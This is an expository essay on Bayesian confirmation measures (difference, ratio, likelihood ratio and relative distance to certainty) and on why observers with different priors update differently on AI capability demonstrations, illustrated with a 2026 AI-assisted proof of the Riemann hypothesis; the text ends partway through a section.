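# How observers with different priors should update on demonstrations of AI capability

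## Priors, evidence and updating

Bayesian updating is a method for revising the probability a person gives to a claim as evidence comes in. The new probability depends on the starting probability and on how strongly the evidence favours the claim over its denial. The method goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric, and many philosophers and statisticians treat it as the standard for how a rational person changes their mind. When an AI system does something in public that no system had done before, people who watched the same event often disagree widely about how far to shift their expectations about AI. Probability theory helps to distinguish mistakes from reasonable differences in their answers.

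On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing. Marcus added that a gifted mathematician had guided the work for months, so the result did not mean that artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability, had arrived. But on the same day the statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, took the proof as a sign that AI systems might within months be good enough at AI research to start improving themselves in a runaway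 spiral, with humanity's survival at stake.

A third observer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had less to revise. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at a dinner, the evening before the news, whether an AI proof was still several years off. Aaronson replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Most forecasters were less accurate. Häggström notes that only days before the news, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, had put the solution in 2035, and that a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

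### Bayes' theorem in odds form

A *demonstration* is a public result, such as a test score, a solved problem or a live showing, that someone offers as evidence of what an AI system can do. A *hypothesis* is a claim that the observer is unsure about. The *prior* is the probability the observer gives the hypothesis before taking the demonstration into account, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards.

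The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. It is easily confused with the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, because everyday English treats "likelihood" and "probability" as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for 2000. About 8% of Americans aged 75 or older died that year, and 57% of the Americans who died were 75 or older. If the hypothesis is that a randomly chosen American died in 2000, and the evidence is that this person was 75 or older, the likelihood is 57% and the posterior is about 8%.

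The calculation is simplest in *odds*: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for the denial of H, with the same P(E) underneath. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

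**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

where the *likelihood ratio*, also called the Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The cancellation has a practical use. An observer who wants to update on a demonstration need not work out how probable it was overall, only how much more probable it was on one supposition than on the other.

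An observer gives a 30% probability to the hypothesis that current AI systems can do original mathematics at a professional level, so their prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. They then see a demonstration that they think is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of about 1.71. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a posterior probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 63%.

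A sceptic who starts at 5% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 4 ends at 17%, and an enthusiast who starts at 80% ends at 94%. Both multiplied their odds by four, as the first observer did, but the first observer gained 33 percentage points, the sceptic 12 and the enthusiast 14. Which of them moved furthest depends on how movement is measured. Philosophers have proposed several measures, and the main four are labelled D, R, L and Z. An observer who starts at exactly zero never moves, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero.

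Ratios from several demonstrations multiply if the demonstrations are independent of one another given whether the hypothesis is true. If the sceptic saw three such demonstrations, each with a ratio of 4, the odds would grow by a factor of 64 and the probability would rise from 5% to 77%. Many writers put ratios on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so that they add instead of multiplying. The unit is then the *bit*. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and the sceptic's three demonstrations total six bits.

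### Two meanings of "convinced"

The sceptic at 17% could truthfully say both "that was strong evidence" and "I still don't believe it". These remarks seem to conflict only because "convinced" and "confirmed" have two meanings. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the sense the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *firmness* if the hypothesis ends up more probable than not. It confirms a hypothesis in the other sense, *relevance*, if it raises the hypothesis's probability, however low that probability remains.

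The mortality figures show that strong evidence can leave a hypothesis improbable. Learning that a person is 75 or older multiplies the odds that the person died in 2000 by about ten, a larger factor than in the example above, but raises the probability only from 0.9% to 8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) makes the same point with a rare disease, which can remain improbable after a positive test. It cites Wesley Salmon, who called the distinction between raising a probability and making it high "extremely fundamental" but "sometimes unnoticed". Marcus's two verdicts, that the proof was amazing and that general intelligence had not arrived, are consistent on this reading. Marcus gave no numbers, so how far the proof moved him is unknown.

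Evidence can also lower a high probability and still leave it high. Suppose an enthusiast who is 95% confident in a hypothesis watches an AI system fail a test, and that failure is twice as likely if the hypothesis is false. The odds on the hypothesis halve, from 19 to 9.5, and its probability drops to about 90%. The enthusiast is still convinced in the sense of firmness, although the failure was evidence against the hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good thought it wrong to call a hypothesis confirmed when evidence had lowered its probability, however close to certainty it remained.

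On the relevance reading of confirmation, if a demonstration raises the probability of a hypothesis, its failure to appear must lower it. The firmness reading has no such requirement. The entry on confirmation gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, but also takes the child's denial as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence prompted the denial. On the relevance reading, these two judgements are incoherent.

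The same numbers determine how far an observer's probability should fall if the demonstration doesn't happen. If the ratio of 4 came from a 40% chance of seeing the demonstration this year if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, the chances of not seeing it are 60% and 90%, a ratio of two thirds. An observer at 30% who doesn't see it by the end of the year should therefore fall to 22%. Before the year begins, this observer expects the demonstration with a probability of 19%, and the average of the two possible posteriors, 63% and 22%, weighted by 19% and 81%, is 30%. A rational observer therefore cannot expect, on average, to be more convinced next year. The enthusiast at 80% would end at 94% after a success and 73% after a failure. Both are above one half, so this person could wrongly claim support from either outcome just by pointing out that they still believe the hypothesis.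 Someone who would not have lowered their probability after another year without a proof is not entitled to treat the proof as evidence when it comes.

### What the hypothesis is about

Marcus and Häggström were also judging different claims. Marcus was judging whether general intelligence has arrived. That is a *capability hypothesis*, a claim about what AI systems can do now. Häggström's spiral of self-improvement is a *forecast hypothesis*, a claim about what AI will do or cause by some later date. A person could agree with Marcus that general intelligence is not here and with Häggström that a runaway process may start within months.

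An observer needs a further premise to get from the capability to the forecast. Häggström's premise is that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. One reply to the alarm is that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who answers that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, then finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be too. Conceding that the problem was easier weakens the case that the model is extraordinarily able, but if Soares is right, it does little to weaken the forecast.

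Betting prices give a rough measure of how far a demonstration can move a forecast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report about a prediction market on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. The price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% in about a week. The odds rose from 1/19 to more than 1, so traders who began at 5% behaved as if the week's news had a likelihood ratio above 19. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but also thought the 5% had been too low. If so, part of the jump was traders correcting their prior, and 19 overstates the weight they gave to the proof itself.

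### The report and the capability

An observer learns a proposition from a demonstration. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) illustrates this with geology, where the evidence is about the visible rocks but is not the rocks themselves. Likewise, the evidence in November 2026 consisted of propositions, not Claude's mathematical ability itself. On the first day, the evidence was that Alpöge had announced a proof, and people have announced many proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that turned out to be wrong.

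By the next day the evidence was much better. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks volunteers had done by then. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, also accepted the proof. After these checks, there was almost no chance of seeing the same evidence without a correct proof.

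A report can get details wrong even when its main result is correct. Alpöge's announcement put the written-out proof at over 250,000 pages, and Marcus and Häggström repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Alpöge admitted three days after the release that the figure was a joke; the real length is about 60,000 pages. Marcus had used the figure to argue that the proof was inelegant, and the correction somewhat weakens that argument, although a 60,000-page proof is still hardly elegant. In other cases the results themselves are wrong. OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated mathematical findings on 6 October 2026, and some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal, according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Anyone who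 updated on the full count on the first day therefore included a few results that did not hold up.

A correct proof does not show what the AI system contributed. Marcus argues that current AI could not have found this one alone. Alpöge's own letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes the human author choosing which two ideas to combine and steering towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. If the letter is accurate, a current model can help to settle a problem of this rank when an expert steers it for months, and the probability of that claim goes to 1. The proof is weaker evidence that a model could do it unaided, because a guided proof might well have appeared even if no model could manage alone.

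The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and that AI's output meets none of these conditions. An observer can accept this argument, which is about the word "proof", without losing any confidence in the Lean code. The code would still be equally strong evidence that AI can settle whether a statement is true, but much weaker evidence that AI can add to human understanding of mathematics.

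### Where priors come from

Most priors are posteriors from earlier evidence. Aaronson's answer at dinner already reflected the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus had also taken a position earlier, and by Häggström's account he rebuked an OpenAI employee in September 2024 for misleading the public by talking about AI solving the problem. Tracing beliefs back this way must eventually reach probabilities that no earlier evidence produced, and philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of them.

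The laws of probability alone do not determine whether a run of successes should make an observer more confident of the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a researcher who sees one hundred black ravens and no others. Some consistent priors raise the researcher's confidence that the next raven will be black, while others leave it unchanged or even lower it. The same is true for someone who has watched AI systems solve a hundred open problems and wonders whether they will solve the next.

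*Permissive* Bayesians, often called subjectivists, accept this. They hold that the probability axioms are the only clear-cut constraint, and that two people can have very different priors without either being irrational. *Impermissive* or objective Bayesians add rules that narrow the range, in the strictest versions to a single correct set of probabilities for any given situation. One common rule tells people to spread their confidence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a third approach, which judges priors partly by the posteriors they lead to. Many positions lie in between. The rest of this analysis starts from observers whose priors differ, without settling which position is right. Even the strictest impermissive Bayesian has to allow for such observers, because the single correct probability depends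 on what a person knows, and someone who has worked with the latest models every day for a year knows things that a newspaper reader does not.

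## Four ways to measure how much a demonstration moves someone

A sceptic, an undecided observer and a believer watch the same demonstration. The hypothesis is again that current AI systems can do original mathematics at a professional level. Their priors are 2%, 30% and 85%, and all three accept a likelihood ratio of 4, so their posteriors are 7.5%, 63.2% and 95.8%. Philosophers have defended formulas that imply the demonstration moved the sceptic less than the believer, others that imply it moved the sceptic more, and others that imply it moved both equally.

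### The four formulas

A *measure of confirmation* is a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The four main measures all concern confirmation in the sense of relevance, so each compares the posterior with the prior. They differ in how they calculate the distance between the two.

Two people can disagree about how far an estimate is from the truth because they measure distance differently. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010), in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, recount that in the 1620s some gentlemen of Florence asked Galileo which of two estimates of a horse's value was worse. The horse was really worth 100 crowns, and one person had valued it at 10 and another at 1,000. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini had chosen the higher estimate, because it was off by 900 crowns and the lower one by only 90. Galileo thought them equally bad, because each was off by a factor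 of ten.

*D*, the probability difference, measures distance as Nozzolini did:

D = posterior − prior

Rudolf Carnap proposed it in 1950. *R*, the probability ratio, follows Galileo:

R = posterior / prior

The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed R in 1921, and the philosopher Peter Milne argued in 1996 that its logarithm is the one true measure of confirmation. Evidence that leaves an observer's probability unchanged gives a D of 0 and an R of 1.

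*L* is the likelihood ratio from the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

L = P(E given H) / P(E given not-H) = posterior odds / prior odds

This measure applies Galileo's idea of distance to odds. I. J. Good advocated it in 1950, and the philosopher Branden Fitelson later defended it. It is also the usual choice among people who debate AI risk online. *Strength of Bayesian evidence*, a reference page by Yudkowsky and So8res on the forum LessWrong, equates the strength of evidence with its relative likelihood.

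Several versions of L are in use. One is in bits. Another, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim introduced in 1952, runs from −1 to 1 and converts a ratio of 4 to 0.6. Every version puts any two cases in the same order, so philosophers call the versions *ordinally equivalent* and usually treat them as a single measure. No two of D, R, L and Z are ordinally equivalent.

*Z*, the relative distance to certainty, is the share of the remaining distance that the evidence covers. It needs two formulas, because favourable evidence takes an observer towards 100% and unfavourable evidence towards 0%:

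Z = (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior), if the evidence raises the probability

Z = (posterior − prior) / prior, if the evidence lowers it

Z therefore runs from −1, when the evidence refutes the hypothesis, to 1, when the evidence proves it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described the formula in 1958 but preferred a variant. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan used the formula in 1975 in a model of medical reasoning. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez named it Z and made the main case for it in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (2007).

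Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez arrived at this measure by asking how a measure should treat conclusive evidence. A proof that the hypothesis is true would take the sceptic from 2% to 100%, a D of 98 points, and the believer from 85% to 100%, a D of 15. They thought conclusive evidence should always outrank inconclusive evidence, whatever the prior. Of the eight measures they had collected, only L met this requirement. To fix the other seven, they divided each score by the score that conclusive evidence would have earned, and all seven became the same formula. For example, the undecided observer gained 33.2 points on D out of a possible 70, which is 0.47. On R, the observer's probability grew by 111% out of a possible 233%, which is also 0.47.

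### One demonstration, three observers

The table applies the four measures to the sceptic, the undecided observer and the believer.

| | Sceptic | Undecided observer | Believer | Who moved most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2% | 30% | 85% | |
| Posterior | 7.5% | 63.2% | 95.8% | |
| D | 5.5 points | 33.2 points | 10.8 points | Undecided observer |
| R | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 | Sceptic |
| L | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | All the same |
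| Z | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.72 | Believer |

The undecided observer moved most as measured by D, because the probability they would give if asked changed by 33 points. D is always small near the ends of the scale. For a likelihood ratio of 4, D is largest for someone who moves from one third to two thirds, and the undecided observer is close to that. Judging open-mindedness by D therefore makes sceptics and believers look stubborn, even when both have updated exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

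The sceptic moved most on R, and now thinks the hypothesis nearly four times as probable as before, although still improbable. The believer started at 85%, so even complete certainty would have given an R of only 1.18.

Z instead measures the share of an observer's doubt that the demonstration removes. The believer's doubt fell from 15% to 4.2%, a reduction of 72%. The sceptic's doubt fell from 98% to 92.5%, a reduction of about 6%.

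L is the same for all three observers because they agreed about the demonstration and differed only in their priors. Of the four measures, only L would show whether the sceptic had given the demonstration less weight than the believer did.

R and Z rank the observers in opposite orders here, as they must whenever several observers accept the same favourable likelihood ratio. L equals R / (1 − Z), the factor by which belief grew divided by the fraction of doubt that remained. The undecided observer's belief grew by a factor of 2.1 and 0.53 of their doubt remained, so L is 2.1 / 0.53 = 4. If L is fixed, anyone with a higher R must have a lower Z.

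Unfavourable evidence changes the order. Suppose an AI system fails in public at something it should manage if the hypothesis is true, and all three observers think the failure is four times as probable if the hypothesis is false. The sceptic drops from 2% to 0.5%, the undecided observer from 30% to 9.7% and the believer from 85% to 58.6%. On D the believer moved most, by 26 points, and the sceptic hardly moved. On Z the sceptic moved most, with a score of −0.75, against −0.68 for the undecided observer and −0.31 for the believer. For unfavourable evidence Z equals R minus 1, so R and Z give the same order. On Z, a success moves believers most and a failure moves sceptics most, even though all three observers agree about how strong each piece of evidence is.

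### Where intuitions divide

Philosophers have tried to choose between the measures by finding pairs of jumps where one seems obviously larger. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi discuss two such pairs. One, from Roberto Festa, compares a jump from 0.000001 to 0.1 with a jump from 0.7 to 0.8. D is almost exactly 0.1 for both. Festa thought the first jump much larger, because a "ridiculously small" probability had become a noticeable one. R and L are also much larger for the first jump, with R at 100,000 against 1.14 and L at about 111,000 against 1.7. Z is larger for the second jump, which covers a third of the distance to certainty, while the first covers a tenth.

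Elliott Sober's example counts against R. It compares a jump in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 with a jump from 0.0001 to 0.001. Sober thought the first was plainly the larger change in plausibility, but R is 9 for the first and 10 for the second. The other three measures are larger for the first jump, as Sober's judgement requires. For example, L is 81 against about 10, and D is 0.8 against 0.0009.

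L is the only measure that fits both intuitions, which counts in its favour. But two examples cannot settle the question, and someone could reasonably reject Festa's intuition. An observer who has gone from one in a million to one in ten still thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and may not feel moved very far.

Jumps in a forecast can be just as hard to compare. The prediction market on P versus NP went from 5% to about 50% in a week. If later news took it from 50% to 95%, D would be 45 points both times and L would be 19 both times. But R would be 10 for the first jump and 1.9 for the second, and Z would be 0.47 and then 0.9. The two jumps would be equal by D and L, but the first would be bigger by R and the second would be bigger by Z.

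L and D can rank the same jumps differently, however. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez give four jumps in probability: from 2% to 32%, from 15% to 48%, from 50% to 75% and from 70% to 98%. D is greatest for the jump from 15% to 48%, R and L for the jump from 2% to 32%, and Z for the jump from 70% to 98%. The jump from 70% to 98% ranks second on L, with a ratio of 21, but last on R.

These conflicts arise only when comparing people or hypotheses with different priors, as arguments about AI demonstrations usually do. When one person judges one hypothesis, the prior is fixed and all four measures rise with the posterior, so they rank any two demonstrations in the same order. For example, an observer who starts at 30% and would go to 63% after one demonstration and 50% after another can call the first one stronger without choosing a measure.

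### Arguments that depend on the measure

Scholars often argue that a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis strongly, or more strongly than other evidence does, without saying which measure of support they are using. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, found that many arguments in the literature on confirmation are valid on some measures and invalid on others, a problem he called *measure sensitivity*.

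One of the arguments concerns the paradox of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to support it, as a black raven does. A common Bayesian reply is that the apple gives some support but, on plausible assumptions, the raven gives far more. Easwaran (2011) explains in *Bayesianism II* that several versions of this reply depend heavily on which measure of support is used.

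Another argument starts by attaching an irrelevant claim to the undecided observer's hypothesis: "current AI systems can do original mathematics at a professional level, and this coin will land heads tomorrow." The prior for the pair of claims is 15% and the posterior after the demonstration is 31.6%, half of what they were for the mathematical claim alone. Most people would say that the demonstration supports the pair less well than it supports the mathematical claim. The support falls from 33 points to 17 on D, from 4 to 2.6 on L, and from 0.47 to 0.20 on Z, but it stays at 2.1 on R because the coin claim halves both the prior and the posterior. A philosopher can therefore use D, L or Z, but not R, to explain why irrelevant additions weaken support. Similarly, suppose a pundit attaches an unrelated prediction to a capability that a demonstration has just supported. With R as the measure,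 the pundit could truthfully claim that the demonstration supports the whole package as strongly as it supports the capability.

One response is to look for the correct measure and discard the arguments that fail on it. But Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, extended Fitelson's work to more measures and showed that no single measure makes all the important arguments valid, so choosing one means discarding some of them. David Christensen argued that having several measures is a good thing, because each captures intuitive comparisons that others miss. His view is easier to accept if the measures answer different questions, as D, R, L and Z appear to do in the case of the three observers. Even then, people still need to say which question they are answering. "This demonstration is much stronger evidence for you than for me" could be true on Z and false on L, so two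 people could argue about it while agreeing on every probability.

### The Matthew effect

The measures disagree partly about whether a demonstration gives more support to the initially more probable of two hypotheses that predicted it equally well. Festa examined this by holding fixed what he called *predictive success*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

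If the answer is yes, the measure shows the *Matthew effect*. The name comes from the line in the Gospel of Matthew that "unto every one that hath shall be given". Roche (2014), in *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties*, sets out six such properties, three for favourable evidence and three for unfavourable. The three in each group differ in whether the more probable hypothesis gains or loses more than the less probable one, less, or the same amount.

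Suppose an AI system solves a hard problem, and an observer had given a 30% prior to "the system reasons well about mathematics in general" and a 5% prior to the rival explanation "the system saw the solution during training". The success was twice as probable under either explanation as the observer thought it was overall, so both probabilities double, to 60% and 10%. R is 2 for both explanations, so they get equal support on that measure. For general reasoning and the leaked solution respectively, D is 30 and 5 points, L is 3.5 and 2.1, and Z is 0.43 and 0.05. D, L and Z therefore show the Matthew effect for favourable evidence, but R does not.

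When two hypotheses have equal predictive success below 1, so that the evidence is unfavourable to both, R and Z each give them the same score, while on D the more probable one loses more. L behaves like D except when the evidence refutes both hypotheses outright, in which case L is zero for each, whatever their priors. Festa had missed this exception, and Roche pointed it out.

A measure could also have the *reverse Matthew effect*, which would give more support to the less probable hypothesis. Festa argued that this is right in some scientific contexts. Roche (2018), in *Is there a place in Bayesian confirmation theory for the Reverse Matthew Effect?*, notes that none of the standard measures has this effect, so all of them are inadequate in those contexts if Festa is right. Roche considers five ways of understanding what a measure of confirmation is for, and finds that each counts against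 the reverse effect.

The Matthew effect concerns two hypotheses held by one person, with predictive success held equal, so it doesn't imply that believers get more out of a demonstration than sceptics do. The sceptic, the undecided observer and the believer are judging one hypothesis with the same likelihood ratio. The hypothesis's predictive success differs between them because each had a different overall expectation of seeing the demonstration. Predictive success always equals R, so it is 3.8 for the sceptic and only 1.1 for the believer. L shows the Matthew effect when one person compares two hypotheses, yet it gives the three observers the same score.

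### Which measure matches people's own judgements

Psychologists have tested which formula comes closest to ordinary people's sense of how strong a piece of evidence is. In the best-known experiment, published in 2007, Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson used two urns and 26 participants. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each participant, the experimenters secretly picked one urn at random and drew ten balls without replacement. After each draw, the participant rated how strongly that ball counted for or against the urn being A, and likewise for B. Participants knew what each urn contained, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities at every step and what each measure predicted.

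The measures soon diverge in this setting. If the first ball is black, the probability of urn A rises from 50% to 66.7%, and if the second is black too, it rises to 80.6%. D falls from 16.7 points for the first ball to 13.9 for the second, and R falls from 1.33 to 1.21. L rises slightly, from 2 to 2.07, because urn B started with fewer black balls, so removing one makes more difference to it. Z rises from 0.33 to 0.42. Someone whose sense of evidence followed D would feel that each further black ball was weaker evidence, while someone whose sense followed Z would feel that it was stronger.

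In the original analysis, L matched the ratings better than several other measures, including D. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez then tested a longer list of measures, including Z, on the same data. They calculated a correlation for each participant, with 1 being a perfect match, and averaged the results. For the hypothesis that the urn was A, the averages were 0.76 for Z, 0.74 for L, 0.62 for R and 0.57 for D. For urn B they were 0.78, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.59, in the same order.

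Z predicted the ratings clearly better than D or R did, and it did better than D for 21 of the 26 people on each hypothesis. Its lead over L was much smaller. Z did better than L for 18 people on each hypothesis, but the difference in averages was not statistically significant for urn A and only borderline for urn B. Two of the three researchers who reported this result had also helped design the original experiment, and all three had just proposed Z as the best measure, so an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

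The posterior performed worst, with averages of 0.49 and 0.51. Participants were evidently judging the strength of the latest evidence (relevance) separately from their overall belief (firmness), even though they had no training in the theory.

The urn experiment doesn't establish that Z or L describes how people respond to AI demonstrations. Its participants all started at 50% and knew exactly how probable each colour was from each urn. Someone watching an AI demonstration may have publicly defended a prior of 2% for years, and may have to guess how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false.

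Powell and Nair (2023), in *Bayesian confirmation and commonsense notions of evidential strength*, calculated the measures from participants' reports of their beliefs instead of using urns, and compared the results with commonsense notions of evidential strength. This method can be used to study beliefs for which no one can calculate a correct answer. Powell and Nair also identified cases where the measures characterise the same participants' updating differently. They argue that psychologists have largely neglected the choice of measure, and that this has held back research on why some groups respond to the same evidence differently from others.

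Suppose a survey about AI finds that a demonstration moves sceptics from 5% to 10% on average, and enthusiasts from 60% to 75%. Measured by D, enthusiasts responded three times as strongly, with 15 points against 5. Measured by R, sceptics responded more, since their probability doubled while the enthusiasts' grew by a quarter. Measured by L, the two groups responded almost equally, at 2.1 for sceptics and 2.0 for enthusiasts. A headline that sceptics ignore evidence about AI could therefore result entirely from the researcher's choice of D.

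There is also evidence that none of the four formulas can fully match human judgement. Each uses only probabilities that involve the hypothesis and the evidence, but experiments in *Determinants of confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, 2007) showed that people's judgements of support sometimes depend on something more. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, also reported evidence against the weaker claim that only probabilities matter so long as the subject matter stays the same. A second-order probability is a probability about what a probability is, so it reflects how settled a person's estimate is. Two observers may both give a hypothesis 30%, one after careful study and the other as a guess. If a demonstration takes both to 63%, they get identical scores on D, R, L and Z.

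## Why observers give the same demonstration different weight

The sceptic, the undecided observer and the believer all accepted a likelihood ratio of 4. Real observers seldom agree on that number. They usually agree that a solved problem would be fairly probable if AI systems can do original mathematics at a professional level, but they disagree about how probable it would be if the systems can't. Someone who thinks a company could produce an impressive result anyway, by showing only its best attempts or by helping the system along, will give that second probability a high value, so their likelihood ratio will be close to 1.

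The LessWrong essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* explains why this probability is hard to estimate. An observer has to suppose that a hypothesis is true, even one they firmly reject, and work out in detail what they would then expect to see. That is easy for familiar cases like a bent coin or a sick patient, but much harder for a world where AI can't do original mathematics and yet a company releases hundreds of new proofs. A doubter needs at least one concrete account of how that could happen, because a vague feeling that something must be wrong with the proofs isn't enough to estimate a probability.

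### A model of a single demonstration

A simple model turns such doubts into a number. Suppose a demonstration is informative with probability q. In an informative demonstration, a system with the capability succeeds 90% of the time and a system without it succeeds 10% of the time. In an uninformative one, the system succeeds 90% of the time whether or not it has the capability, perhaps because it had already seen the answer. The observer can't tell which kind they are watching, and assumes that the chance of its being informative doesn't depend on whether the capability exists. They therefore average over the two kinds:

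P(success if the capability is present) = 0.9q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9

P(success if the capability is absent) = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

likelihood ratio = 0.9 / (0.9 − 0.8q)

If an observer's q is 0.9, the denominator is 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, and the ratio is 5. If q is 0.1, the denominator is 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82, and the ratio is about 1.1. The ratio of 4 in the earlier examples corresponds to q of about 0.84.

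A failure also has a likelihood ratio, since its probability is 0.1 if the capability is present and 0.1 + 0.8q if it is absent. The table gives both ratios and the resulting posteriors for someone whose prior is 30%.

| q | Ratio after a success | Posterior after a success | Ratio after a failure | Posterior after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 79% | 1/9 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 68% | 1/8.2 | 5% |
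| 0.5 | 1.8 | 44% | 1/5 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 32% | 1/1.8 | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% |

Two people with the same prior of 30% can therefore watch the same success and end at 68% and 32% without either making a calculation error. A low q is also different from a low prior. A sceptic who starts at 2% but has a q of 0.9 multiplies their odds by 5 and ends at 9%. Measured by L, this is a much larger update than going from 30% to 32%.

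The ratio falls quickly as doubt increases. Going from q = 1 to q = 0.5 cuts it from 9 to 1.8, close to 1, the value at which the demonstration provides no evidence. Making the task harder does little to help. Even if a system without the capability could never succeed in an informative demonstration, the ratio would be 1/(1 − q), which is 10 for an observer with q = 0.9 but only 1.1 for an observer with q = 0.1. To persuade the doubtful observer, a company would do better to remove a reason for doubt than to pick a harder problem, unless the harder problem also removes one. For example, an unsolved problem removes the worry that the answer was leaked.

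An observer who distrusts demonstrations should still take failures seriously. With q = 0.1, a success multiplies the odds by 1.1, but a failure divides them by 1.8. Uninformative demonstrations seldom fail, so a failure suggests that the system failed a real test.

A success can also make a sceptic more suspicious of the demonstration. Suppose the 2% sceptic and the 85% believer both start with q = 0.5. After a success, by Bayes' theorem, the probability that the demonstration was informative falls to 11% for the sceptic and 46% for the believer. The sceptic's new suspicion follows correctly from their prior, though it may look like an excuse. They would go wrong only if they then recalculated the likelihood ratio with 11% in place of 50%, which would count the same success twice.

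### What lowers q

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 drew reactions that imply very different values of q. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an internal AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The best-known result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude had not yet proved. The model proved that no zeros of the zeta function lie in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced.

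In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote the next day that "from the initial report, we can tell almost nothing". He thought the model might be a step towards general intelligence, or might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short comments from mathematicians, has a very different tone. Tim Santens had previously considered the result on the zeta function "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called the model's solutions to two unrelated problems deeply creative. He recognised in both a favourite technique of his own, from work with Sabine Braun that Hannah Alpert later extended.

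Part of this difference arises because the observers were testing different hypotheses. Marcus was asking whether the results generalise outside mathematics. A system trained narrowly on checkable proofs could produce them without general ability, so q is low for that hypothesis. Sauer and Santens were judging mathematical ability, for which q is much higher on the same 722 manuscripts. Sauer also had information that Marcus lacked. Someone who invented a technique can judge how surprising it is to see it used in an unrelated problem, and an observer needs that judgement to estimate how probable the solution would be without real ability.

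Observers also have more specific reasons for doubt.

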